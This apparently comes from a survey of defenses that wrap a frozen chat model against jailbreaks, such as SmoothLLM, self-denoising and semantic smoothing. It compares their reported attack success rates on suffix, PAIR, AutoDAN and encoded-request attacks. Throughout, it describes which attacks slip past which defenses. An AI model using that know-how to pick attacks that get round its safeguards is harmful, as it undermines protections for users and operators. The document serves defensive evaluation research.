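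To check the training-based explanation, Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public collections of safety-training data and found no deliberately broken-up prompts. This fits the account Jain and colleagues gave in 2023, although the companies that built the five models may have used different, private data.

### Training on random splits

Jain and colleagues suggested applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that a model would also learn to refuse retokenized requests. This is an option for developers but not for defenders with a frozen model. Several groups have since tried parts of the idea.

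The clearest success is in task accuracy rather than refusals. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After normal fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% correctly with the usual tokens, but random splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. Fine-tuning on enough random splits removed this loss without reducing accuracy on the usual tokens. When Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging splits, the normally trained model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while the best model trained on random splits scored 69.6%.

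They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting ten solved examples, split into tokens at random, before each question. On randomly split questions about letters, a frozen Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 81.7% with these examples and 70.3% with examples that used the usual tokens. On six other benchmarks, the gains were between 0.8 and 4.7 points. All of these tests involved question answering, so they don't show whether examples of refusals would similarly restore refusals.

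Other training experiments gave smaller benefits. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that further training with dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.4 helped a model generalize, while higher rates produced tokens too unlike those it had seen before. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen 3 on many splits of the same science questions, and its accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Most of that gain came from additional training on the task, since fine-tuning on the same number of copies in the usual tokens raised accuracy on random splits to 73.7%. Accuracy on normally tokenized questions also rose, so the relative loss from random splits was almost unchanged at about 8.6%, although Ghosh and Jyothi describe the method as an effective remedy.

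The results for refusals are less encouraging. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful prompts that had been altered with added spaces, changed letters and similar edits. The attack success rate fell in three of the five model families, but those models' refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 19 to 61 percentage points. They also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but found no version that worked reliably across random seeds. These experiments updated only a small set of added weights, so full safety training might do better.

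Even successful training could defeat the purpose of the front end. A model that responded identically to every split of a text would refuse a retokenized request as reliably as a normal one, but retokenizing a suffix would not change its effect either. Ordinary text contains little of the gibberish found in suffixes, so training on random splits of it might still leave the suffix more fragile than the request, but this is a conjecture.

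## Masking and refilling prompts before a chat model

Self-denoising hides some of a prompt's words and has the frozen model guess them, whereas retokenization keeps every word. Ji and colleagues tested self-denoising on Vicuna as well as on classifiers. For chat prompts, they let the model fill a gap with a word or a punctuation mark, and instructed it to make the language clearer and more natural while keeping the original meaning and tone.

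### Voting on replies instead of labels

A program can't count free-text replies the way it counts labels, so Ji and colleagues use the same judge-based vote as SmoothLLM. Vicuna refills ten masked copies of the prompt and answers each one. A judge model marks the replies, and the system returns a random reply from the majority, so the user receives an answer to one of the refilled copies rather than to the original prompt.

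Ten copies take ten calls to refill, ten to answer and ten to judge, for a total of 30 calls where the model alone would take one. Masking without refilling takes 20. If the system processes the copies in parallel, the user waits for about three successive calls, but the operator still pays for all 30. Ji and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation, though they give no timings for the chat model.

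Ji and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge in their experiments. It rated replies from 1 to 10, with 10 only for those that fully answered the harmful request. Its instructions included that request in plain words, but in a deployed system the judge would receive only the attacker's disguised version. Ji and colleagues print one set of judge instructions and don't say whether the judge used in the vote also received the plain request. If it did, the vote was probably more accurate in the test than it would be in deployment.

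With such a capable judge, the vote may not be necessary. A service could answer the original prompt once and withhold the answer if the judge finds it harmful. That takes two calls and leaves harmless prompts unaltered, but Ji and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. The voting system returns a harmful reply whenever most of the replies are harmful, even though the judge has marked that reply as a jailbreak. This rule makes more sense with a crude judge that only looks for refusal phrases and so marks every other reply, including good answers to harmless questions. The system couldn't withhold every marked reply in that case.

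### Random characters in SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, makes copies of a prompt, changes a set share of the characters in each, and has the model answer the copies without repairing them. The changes insert random characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous stretch. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, the success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The defense was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

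Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee, but it rests on an assumption about the attack. They suppose that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. If a prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the program replaces M characters at random, one copy escapes the attack with a probability of about

$$\alpha \approx \sum_{i=k}^{M} \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}$$

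This version ignores the small chance that a random replacement reproduces the original character. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If k is 8, replacing 10% of the characters disables the suffix in about 79% of copies, and a vote over ten copies succeeds about 99% of the time. Replacing 5% changes only eight characters, and all eight would have to fall in the suffix to disable it. That happens in fewer than 1% of copies, so the vote almost always fails.

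Unlike the masking certificate, this guarantee covers only suffixes that meet the fragility assumption, and the evidence for that assumption comes from suffixes not designed to survive random changes.

Robey and colleagues tried to find sturdier suffixes. The usual suffix search needs gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, and SmoothLLM doesn't provide them. So they optimized suffixes against a stand-in that does, which adds the noise to tokens instead of characters. These suffixes were no stronger against SmoothLLM itself than ones prepared for an undefended model. This is better evidence than a transfer test, although a closer stand-in might produce stronger attacks.

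The noise also makes the model less useful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9% and Llama 2's from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that returns the answer to the original prompt unless every copy produced a jailbreak. They report that it follows instructions as well as the undefended model and remains about as robust. The description probably contains a mistake. Most damaged copies of a suffix attack produce safe replies, so the variant as described would return the answer to the original prompt with the suffix intact and would not be robust.

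### The 2024 test on Vicuna

Ji and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna 1.5 on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, so each request accounts for two percentage points. They compared SelfDenoise with SmoothLLM and RanMASK, using ten copies for each defense. The transfer attacks were optimized suffixes and PAIR prompts. They also ran PAIR directly against each defended system, with at most 20 attempts per request.

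At a noise rate of 30%, the defense success rates against transferred suffixes were 24% for SmoothLLM, 86% for RanMASK and 100% for SelfDenoise. Against adaptive PAIR, the rates were 50% for SmoothLLM, 66% for RanMASK and 68% for SelfDenoise, compared with 28% for Vicuna alone. SelfDenoise had the highest rate in both tests, but it beat RanMASK against PAIR by a single request.

Ji and colleagues did not run the suffix search against the defended systems because it needs the target's next-token probabilities, which a vote over ten replies does not expose. The 100% figure therefore applies only to suffixes found by a search that did not account for masking. The stand-in that Robey and colleagues built for SmoothLLM shows that a suffix search can be tested against a defended system without the system's own probabilities.

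The adaptive PAIR test was fairly short, whereas the earlier backtranslation experiments had allowed PAIR up to 60 attempts. PAIR still defeated SelfDenoise on 16 of the 50 requests. All the results come from single runs on one model from 2023. Pratap and colleagues ran their own test on other models in 2026.

A 30% noise rate also damages more words when it applies to characters. RanMASK and SelfDenoise hide 30% of the words, while SmoothLLM changes 30% of the characters, which leaves a five-letter word intact only about 17% of the time. Robey and colleagues had tested rates of at most 20% and recommended keeping the rate low enough to preserve the prompt's meaning. At its best rate for each attack, SmoothLLM scored 86% against suffixes and 56% against adaptive PAIR. It still trailed SelfDenoise, but by much less than the 76-point gap against suffixes at 30%.

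### Refusals and attacks stopped

Much of the ranking depends on the metric, because the defense success rate does not count confused replies as successes. Ji and colleagues found that SmoothLLM and RanMASK produced more confused replies as the noise increased. They reviewed the replies by hand and removed the confused ones from the automatic judge's count of successes.

Ji and colleagues also published the share of confused replies. At 30% noise, it was 76% for SmoothLLM, 14% for RanMASK and zero for SelfDenoise against suffixes, and 18%, 8% and zero against adaptive PAIR. In the table below, "refused" is the published defense success rate, and "stopped" is that rate plus the share of confused replies. Ji and colleagues do not calculate this sum. SelfDenoise has one column because it produced no confused replies at any noise level. All figures are percentages.

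| Attack | Noise rate | SmoothLLM, refused | SmoothLLM, stopped | RanMASK, refused | RanMASK, stopped | SelfDenoise, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, transferred | 5 | 86 | 90 | 88 | 88 | 92 |
| Suffix, transferred | 15 | 74 | 96 | 88 | 96 | 100 |
| Suffix, transferred | 30 | 24 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR, transferred | 5 | 62 | 62 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| PAIR, transferred | 15 | 72 | 76 | 60 | 64 | 72 |
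| PAIR, transferred | 30 | 54 | 78 | 78 | 86 | 86 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 5 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 15 | 56 | 60 | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| PAIR, adaptive | 30 | 50 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 |

At 30% noise, all three defenses stopped every transferred suffix. SmoothLLM and SelfDenoise each stopped 68% of adaptive PAIR attacks, and RanMASK stopped 74%. With only 50 requests, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

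RanMASK and SelfDenoise hide words at the same rates, so comparing their "stopped" columns shows what refilling adds. In eight of the nine rows, RanMASK leads by at most six points or SelfDenoise by at most eight, a difference of no more than four requests. Against adaptive PAIR at 5% noise, however, SelfDenoise leads by 24 points, with no confused replies on either side. That exceeds the usual 95% margin of about 19 points, but it is the largest of nine differences, and the lead does not appear against transferred PAIR at the same rate or against adaptive PAIR at 15%. It could be chance, or refilling might help against PAIR when few words are missing. Repeating the 5% test with more requests would help show which.

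Refilling therefore keeps prompts intelligible to Vicuna, but apart from that one row it doesn't visibly stop more attacks than masking alone. Ji and colleagues conclude that SelfDenoise defends best against every attack, which holds at 30% noise under their definition of success. Robey and colleagues mention judges that go further and classify confused replies as jailbreaks. Under such a judge, suffix attacks on SmoothLLM at 30% noise would succeed at least 76% of the time, whereas the "stopped" column implies a rate of zero.

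### Why intelligibility matters to ordinary users

It does no harm if a chat model fails to understand a harmful request, but a front end treats every prompt alike, so the same noise can also confuse Vicuna about a harmless question. PAIR's prompts are the better guide to harmless prompts because they are fluent, like most ordinary prompts. At 30% noise, SmoothLLM left Vicuna confused by between 18% and 24% of them, and RanMASK by 8%. If harmless prompts fared similarly, many users would have to ask again, and SelfDenoise would have a real advantage.

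Ji and colleagues measured Alpaca's clean accuracy as a classifier, but not how well Vicuna answered harmless prompts with any of the defenses in place.

A refilled prompt may also make sense but differ in meaning from the one the user wrote. Suppose someone asks, "How do I remove a tick from my dog?" and the program hides "tick" and "dog". Vicuna might refill the question as "How do I remove a stain from my shirt?" and answer it fluently. Other copies would hide different words, and some would preserve the question. The vote would not single out those copies, because the judge checks whether each reply is harmful and would mark all ten as safe. The system would then pick one of the ten replies at random.

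The same effect could raise the defense success rate. If refilling replaces the key word in a harmful request, Vicuna may answer a different, harmless question. The judge's instructions give irrelevant replies the lowest rating, and the manual review, as described, removed only replies that expressed confusion. Some of the attacks counted as refused under SelfDenoise may instead have received harmless answers to altered requests. Ji and colleagues do not report how many.

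They also claim no certificate against jailbreaks, and a mask rate of 30% would be too low to support one.

### No jailbreak results for CluCERT

The abstract of *CluCERT* mentions experiments on "jailbreak defense scenarios". However, neither the conference paper by Wang and colleagues nor the longer version with appendices contains a jailbreak test. Wang and colleagues did use a chat model, the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5, to classify 2,000 texts from each of two collections under TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

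| Defense | SST-2, TextBugger | SST-2, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 52.3 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 42.6 |
| SelfDenoise | 44.6 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 30.9 |
| CluCERT | 41.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 26.9 |

SelfDenoise thus beats RanMASK on Vicuna as well as on Alpaca, and the Vicuna test was ten times as large. CluCERT, which takes a vote over copies in which random words are replaced with synonyms, lowers the rates by another three to five points. But the model only had to choose a label in these tests, so they don't show whether it would refuse a disguised harmful request.

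It isn't clear from CluCERT's design how well it would handle optimized suffixes either. The program keeps any word for which it finds no suitable synonym, so much of a gibberish suffix might pass through unchanged. The earlier step that drops uninformative words could remove the suffix, but only if the language model that ranks words by importance ranks the gibberish low.

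## Voting over several rewrites of a prompt

Like SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth takes a vote over altered copies of a prompt, but its copies are readable rewrites instead of texts with random errors. Ji, Hou and colleagues designed it to stop fluent jailbreaks as well as gibberish ones without making ordinary prompts unintelligible (*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, 2024). Ji and Hou also led the 2024 work on self-denoising, and several inventors of SmoothLLM worked on SemanticSmooth.

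The frozen model rewrites the prompt ten times and answers each rewrite. The rest works as in self-denoising, with a judge-based vote and 30 model calls per prompt.

### Seven ways to rewrite a prompt

Each type of rewriting is simply an instruction to the frozen model. Ji and colleagues show what Vicuna did with a harmless request for a detailed review of the film *The Social Network*, which had to be in English and entirely in lower case:

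| Transformation | What the model does | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | fixes typos and grammar | almost none |
| Verb tense | puts every verb in the past tense | keeps both requirements, but "Write" becomes "Wrote" |
| Synonyms | replaces verbs and nouns | keeps both requirements; the review becomes a "critique" |
| Translation | rewrites the prompt in French | keeps both requirements |
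| Summary | shortens the prompt | keeps the lower case, drops the requirement to use English |
| Paraphrase | rewords the whole prompt | keeps both requirements |
| Reformatting | arranges the prompt under headings | keeps both requirements |

The missing requirement would do no harm here, because Vicuna would answer an English request in English anyway. But a summary of a longer prompt could easily drop something the user needed.

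Ji and colleagues expected different transformations to suit different inputs. Much of an optimized suffix looks like spelling errors, so correcting the spelling changes a large part of it. Changing the tense does little because the suffix contains few recognizable verbs. PAIR's prompts are correctly spelled, so a spell checker doesn't change them. They use an invented situation to get the model to comply, and a summary may leave that situation out. An ordinary request contains nothing to remove, so the lightest edit is best.

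Their results support this only in part. Against suffixes prepared for the undefended Vicuna, a vote over ten spelling-corrected copies still let 14% of attacks through. Only changing the tense did worse, at 22%, while a vote over ten summaries let through 4%. Summaries also did best against fluent jailbreaks, though not always by removing the fiction. The summary of one PAIR prompt dropped the world where crime was legal but kept the fictional character. Another PAIR prompt asked for a detective's account of a possible murder, and Vicuna still answered it after spelling correction, a change of tense, synonym replacement or translation.

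### A trained selector for a frozen model

Summaries stop the most attacks but also lose the most detail. With a vote over ten summaries, the share of instructions that Vicuna followed on InstructionFollow, the 541-instruction benchmark that Lin and colleagues also used, fell from 46.8% to 29.1%. With ten spelling-corrected copies it fell only to 42.9%. To avoid choosing one transformation for every prompt, Ji and colleagues trained a selector that reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each of the seven. It consists of an existing sentence encoder, which turns text into numbers, and one added layer. Training adjusts its parameters θ to maximize

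$$\mathbb{E}_{x',T}\big[-\mathrm{Judge}(F(T(x')))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[\mathrm{Correct}(F(T(x)))\big]$$

Here x' is an attacked prompt, x an ordinary one, T a transformation that the selector picks, and F the chat model. Judge equals 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and Correct equals 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The selector therefore earns a point when the model refuses a rewritten attack or correctly answers a rewritten ordinary prompt, and loses one otherwise. The training data were 50 prompts with optimized suffixes, 50 from PAIR and 50 from InstructionFollow, all different from the test prompts.

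The rewriting needs no training, as Ji and colleagues point out, but the selector does. Training it uses only the frozen chat model's replies, so a defender could do it through an API. The defender would still have to collect attacks and harmless prompts with checkable answers, and might have to repeat the work after switching chat models or when new attacks appear. Versions that always use one transformation, or pick one at random, don't need this training.

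After training, the selector favored summaries and reformatting for attacked prompts, and spelling correction and changes of tense for ordinary ones. In effect, it detects attacks and rewrites suspicious prompts more heavily, much like the detector Jain and colleagues proposed putting in front of a paraphraser. Both approaches are weak against attacks that resemble ordinary requests. Here, such attacks would mostly receive light edits, which let about half of PAIR's prompts through on Vicuna.

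The reward also does not encourage the selector to mix transformations. It scores one rewrite at a time, so for any prompt the expected reward is highest when the selector puts all its probability on the best transformation. Ji and colleagues found that the trained selector concentrated on a few choices. For an attacked prompt, the vote is therefore largely over repeated summaries.

### Results on three chat models

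The tests used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and three chat models: Vicuna (13 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion), and GPT-3.5. The attacks were optimized suffixes, PAIR, and AutoDAN. The selector was not trained on AutoDAN prompts or AlpacaEval questions.

The first three columns below give the success rates of transfer attacks on Vicuna. The last two give the share of InstructionFollow instructions that the model followed and its win rate on 200 AlpacaEval prompts. All figures are percentages.

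| Defense | Suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| Single paraphrase | 20 | 36 | 50 | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |
| Ten summaries | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Ten rewrites, random types | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
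| Ten rewrites, trained selector | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of the prompt and refuses if the model classifies any of the shortened versions as harmful. It stopped the most attacks but wrongly flagged 17.5% of the InstructionFollow prompts and 20.4% of the AlpacaEval prompts. SemanticSmooth with the selector scored close to the undefended model on both benchmarks while stopping at least 74% of each type of attack.

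The selector mostly benefits ordinary users. Compared with ten summaries, it stopped one more suffix attack, four more PAIR attacks and one more AutoDAN attack out of 50 each, differences that could easily be due to chance. On harmless prompts, it scored 15 points higher on InstructionFollow and 21 points higher on AlpacaEval, which are large differences even for tests of this size.

This benefit depends on how well the chat model rewrites its own prompts. With the selector, GPT-3.5 lost only about two points on each benchmark, but Llama 2 fell from 44.7% to 31.1% on InstructionFollow. Spelling correction alone lowered Llama 2's score to 29.7%, although it is supposed to be the gentlest of the seven rewrites. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies heavily on the target model. A defender could use a different model for the rewriting, but would then have to run two models.

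It is less clear how much the vote itself contributes. The best available comparison is on GPT-3.5, where the same model family wrote both the single paraphrases and the ten copies. PAIR succeeded on 28 of the 50 requests with one paraphrase and on 25 with a vote over ten. Choosing the transformations at random did not help either. A random mixture should outvote the failures if the seven transformations fail on different requests. On Vicuna, however, 44% of PAIR prompts succeeded against the mixture, compared with an average of 43% against the seven used separately. For AutoDAN, both figures were 44%. With only 50 requests, these results are suggestive at best, but they fit the earlier point that a vote cannot help when most of a prompt's copies fail.

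Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN against each complete system. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Defense | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, AutoDAN | Llama 2, PAIR | Llama 2, AutoDAN | GPT-3.5, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 90 | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Single paraphrase | 70 | 60 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 48 | 56 | 4 | 28 | 36 |
| Ten summaries | 38 | 46 | 0 | 22 | 26 |
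| Trained selector | 34 | 42 | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The selector at least halved the attack success rate in every column. Its 36-point lead over a single paraphrase against PAIR on Vicuna is too large to be chance. It also leads SmoothLLM on Vicuna by 14 points (seven requests) against each attack, but that is within the margin of error for each test separately. Adaptive attacks still succeeded on more than a third of the requests to Vicuna.

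These rates are not directly comparable with those for transfer attacks. Against the undefended Llama 2, PAIR's prompts succeeded 86% of the time in the transfer test and 16% in the adaptive test, probably because the transfer test used prompts already known to work. The adaptive results also include no suffix search, so the 2% in the transfer table shows only that suffixes rarely work after rewriting if they were not designed to withstand it.

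The published version of the paper, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025), has a somewhat different set of tests from the preprint. Its abstract mentions manually written jailbreaks, an automatic attack called PromptRS, and PiQA question answering alongside AlpacaEval. It calls the robustness "strong", while the preprint called it "state-of-the-art".

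### What a suffix means once rewritten

Rewriting can also be used to study optimized suffixes. When Vicuna paraphrased an attacked prompt, it often turned the gibberish suffix into a readable instruction about how to answer. One suffix became a request to use mathematics in a humorous way, and Vicuna's harmful answer to the unrewritten prompt had also included a promise of humorous mathematics.

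Ji and colleagues sorted 100 such paraphrases by hand. In 25 of them the suffix had become a demand for a particular output format, in 23 a reference to programming code, in 17 a change of tone, in 10 a role or scenario, and in 8 a request for another language. In the other 17 the suffix had disappeared. Fluent jailbreaks use these strategies too, so Ji and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of attack work in similar ways.

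They tested the idea with online workers. Each worker saw one of Vicuna's replies and two rewritten prompts, and had to pick the prompt that produced the reply. The two prompts made the same harmful request but came from different suffixes. Guessing would be right half the time. The workers chose correctly 74% of the time when Vicuna had paraphrased the prompts, 68% when it had summarized them and 62% when it had corrected their spelling.

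So the suffix does influence what the reply contains, but this doesn't explain why the model stops refusing. The exact string seems to contribute something that its readable translation lacks. If the hidden instruction were enough, the readable version should jailbreak Vicuna too, but suffix attacks succeeded only 12% of the time with ten paraphrased copies. Vicuna also wrote both the paraphrase and the reply, so it may have picked up the same few recognizable words both times.

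### An independent test with encoded requests

The most detailed outside test comes from *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The team, which is separate from the group behind SelfDenoise, used SemanticSmooth as a baseline for its own defense. It encoded each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, in eleven ways. Five encodings were text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 (a standard code that turns data into letters and digits) and an unfinished computer program. The other six put the request into an image.

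Their version of SemanticSmooth used only summaries, written by a separate small model, and five copies instead of ten. They later repeated the whole test with ten. The main measure is an ensemble attack success rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the eleven encodings obtains a harmful answer:

$$\text{ensemble ASR} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\;\max_{a\in A}\; s_a(b)$$

B is the set of requests, A the set of attacks, and s_a(b) equals 1 if attack a succeeds on request b and 0 if it fails. This is the right measure for an attacker who can try every encoding. The results on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, were as follows, in percent:

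| Attack | No defense | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 47 | 40 | 44 |
| Formal logic | 26 | 42 | 35 |
| Classical Chinese | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Base64 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Unfinished program | 59 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of all eleven | 26.7 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| Any of the eleven | 89 | 81 | 83 |

Voting over five summaries lowered the ensemble rate by eight points, about as much as repeated runs of the same configuration could differ on this model. The rate for the attack that hid the request in an unfinished program clearly fell, from 59% to 2%, because summarizing the program left the model nothing to complete. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole ensemble gain to this one attack.

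Some other encoded attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that voting caused this. The undefended model answered each prompt once, while the defense tried five phrasings. If most of the phrasings produced a harmful answer, the vote returned a harmful answer even when the single original query had failed to produce one. Alternatively, the summaries may sometimes have restated an encoded request in plainer words, so the target model didn't have to decode it.

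Doubling the number of copies from five to ten changed little. Ten copies stopped the attacker on four requests that five had not protected, but failed on six that five had protected. If the number of copies made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise about three times in four (p = 0.75). For the six image attacks, the defense rewrote only the text and passed the same image to the model in every copy, so adding copies left the attack intact. For the text encodings, a bigger vote can help only if most summaries of a given prompt already neutralize the attack.

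The average success rate over attacks fell slightly even as the ensemble rate rose. For example, suppose two attacks each break requests 1 and 2 out of four. The average success rate is 50%, and an attacker who tries both breaks half the requests. If the first attack now breaks only request 1 and the second breaks requests 2 and 3, the average drops to 37.5%, but the attacker can break three of the four requests. The defense would appear to have improved if it were evaluated only by the average.

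In their first implementation, Zhang and colleagues gave SemanticSmooth's internal judge the plain harmful request, which could have affected the self-denoising results. The figures above come from a corrected version. The correction changed ensemble rates by −4 to +7 points across SemanticSmooth and a second baseline, so the judge's extra information had not been hiding a large weakness.

The system refused 24% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 26% for the undefended model. Summarizing may make such prompts sound less alarming. These figures come from an early sample that covered only two of the benchmark's ten categories, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the measurement for SemanticSmooth on the balanced sample they used later. On a second model, the eight-billion-parameter InternVL3, over-refusal was 50% with the defense and 53% without it, and the ensemble attack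 success rate was 83% with the defense and 94% without it. The over-refusal rate also does not measure how often a summary leaves out requirements, which is where Ji and colleagues found the largest losses.

The 81% should not be applied to a text-only chat model, because six of the eleven attacks reached the target through a channel that SemanticSmooth did not alter. Among the text attacks, formal logic alone succeeded on 42% of the requests with five copies, and set theory alone succeeded on 44% with ten, so an attacker who could choose among the five text encodings would have done at least that well. Without the defense, the corresponding minimum is 59%. The attacks were also not tuned to SemanticSmooth, and tuned ones might succeed more often. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues did not use the trained selector, though it favors summaries for attacks anyway, and they tested two fairly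 small open models that may refuse less reliably than larger ones.

SemanticSmooth was more useful when combined with Zhang and colleagues' own defense, which decodes an encoded prompt and passes the result to a safety classifier. That defense failed mainly on the program attack, which summaries stop. Together, the two lowered the ensemble rate to 30%, compared with 43% for the best configuration without SemanticSmooth. However, the combined system over-refused 84% of the time, and the group tested it with only one classifier and one target model.

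### Later versions and reimplementations

Lin and colleagues reuse all seven transformations in disrupt-and-rectify smoothing but change the final step. If the vote accepts the prompt, the system answers the user's original question instead of one of the rewrites, so clumsy rewording doesn't make the answer worse. The formula assumes that the system has the plain question, separate from any jailbreak text. A real service has only the text that the user sent, so if a jailbreak passed the vote, the model would answer the complete jailbreak prompt.

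Other reimplementations may differ from the original in ways that affect the result. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm*, for example, defaults to three copies and a "random" type of rewriting. A test with those settings would probably be weak evidence about ten copies and a trained selector, although the results on Vicuna suggest that the choice of transformation matters more than the number of copies. Pratap and colleagues used seven copies in their 2026 audit, and semantic jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with the defense than without it.

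## An independent test on six open-weight models in 2026

Most of the results for self-denoising and semantic smoothing come from their inventors, who used chat models from 2022 and 2023. In a 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested both methods, along with SmoothLLM and three other defenses, on newer models that anyone can download. A downloaded model is protected only by its training and whatever wrapper its operator adds, whereas a company that serves a model through an API can also screen replies and suspend abusive accounts.

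### Models, prompts and predictions

The six models were Gemma 4 from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 from Microsoft, Granite 4.1 from IBM, OLMo 3.1 from the Allen Institute, and Qwen 3.6 from Alibaba. They had between 14 and 35 billion parameters and ran on one workstation through Ollama, a program for using open-weight models locally.

Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub, Discord and research datasets, and wrote some themselves. The prompts rely on role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and reworded instructions. They average about 400 tokens, roughly a page of text.

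For each defense, the team wrote down the assumption it depends on and the pattern of results to expect if semantic jailbreaks violate that assumption. They fixed these predictions before looking at the data:

| Front end | Settings | Assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | ten copies, 10% of characters changed | a few changed characters disable the attack | ASR at or above the undefended rate |
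| Self-denoising | seven copies, 30% of the text masked | refilling removes the attack and keeps the meaning | the model rebuilds the attack, and results follow its own tendency to refuse |
| Semantic smoothing | seven rewrites | rewrites that keep the meaning break the attack | ASR at or above the undefended rate, with lopsided votes on each prompt |

A clear drop in the ASR would refute the predictions for SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing. The prediction for self-denoising is harder to refute because Pratap and colleagues also expected the seven-copy vote to add noise, which could raise or lower the ASR. They describe their settings as the inventors' defaults, but the original jailbreak tests of both self-denoising and semantic smoothing used ten copies.

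Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled each reply as a jailbreak or not. Three people checked a subset of its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote, but the paper doesn't report the size of the subset or how often the reviewers agreed with the classifier.

### Two models account for nearly everything

The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No defense | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing | SmoothLLM |
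|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 36 | 32 | 38 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 28 | 62.5 | 49 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 15.17 |

On average, self-denoising helped a little and the other two did slight harm, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The averages also don't match any individual model's results. Four models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so a front end could not improve their results. All 80 successful jailbreaks in the undefended test came from Phi-4 and Granite, so the evidence about protection comes from those two models.

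Self-denoising halved the rate on Granite and raised it by half on Phi-4. The usual test for two proportions, each measured on n prompts, is

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two. For Phi-4, p̄ is 0.30 and z is 1.85, which gives a p-value of 0.064. The rise is therefore not significant at the 5% level. For Granite, z is 4.01 in the other direction, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests. A 95% interval puts Granite's improvement between 15 and 41 percentage points.

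This test treats the two sets of conversations as unrelated, although both used the same 100 prompts. In a paired test, Phi-4's rise would be significant if the outcome changed on 37 or fewer prompts. Pratap and colleagues did not run a paired test, but they have released their records, so others could run one.

The test used 200 conversations per model for semantic smoothing instead of 100, and the paper does not explain why. The increases under semantic smoothing on Granite and Phi-4 could easily be chance (p = 0.28 and 0.15). But even if the second hundred conversations were repeats that added no information, the 95% intervals would rule out a protective effect of more than about seven points on Granite or four on Phi-4.

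Pratap and colleagues present SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 (p = 0.03) as a case of a defense doing harm. They suspect that the random characters leave the story intact but disturb the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse. Their explanation is similar to the finding that unusual token splits can weaken refusals. If they are right, more noise should make Phi-4 comply more often, but they did not test this.

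The paper compares five defenses on six models but does not adjust its significance tests for the 30 comparisons. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.0017. Among the results for the three front ends, only the improvement on Granite meets that threshold.

### Increases that a filter cannot cause

Two of the other defenses, erase-and-check and the perplexity filter, happen to provide a check on these results. Both block prompts that show signs of an attack and pass the rest on unchanged, so they can lower the ASR but cannot make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse.

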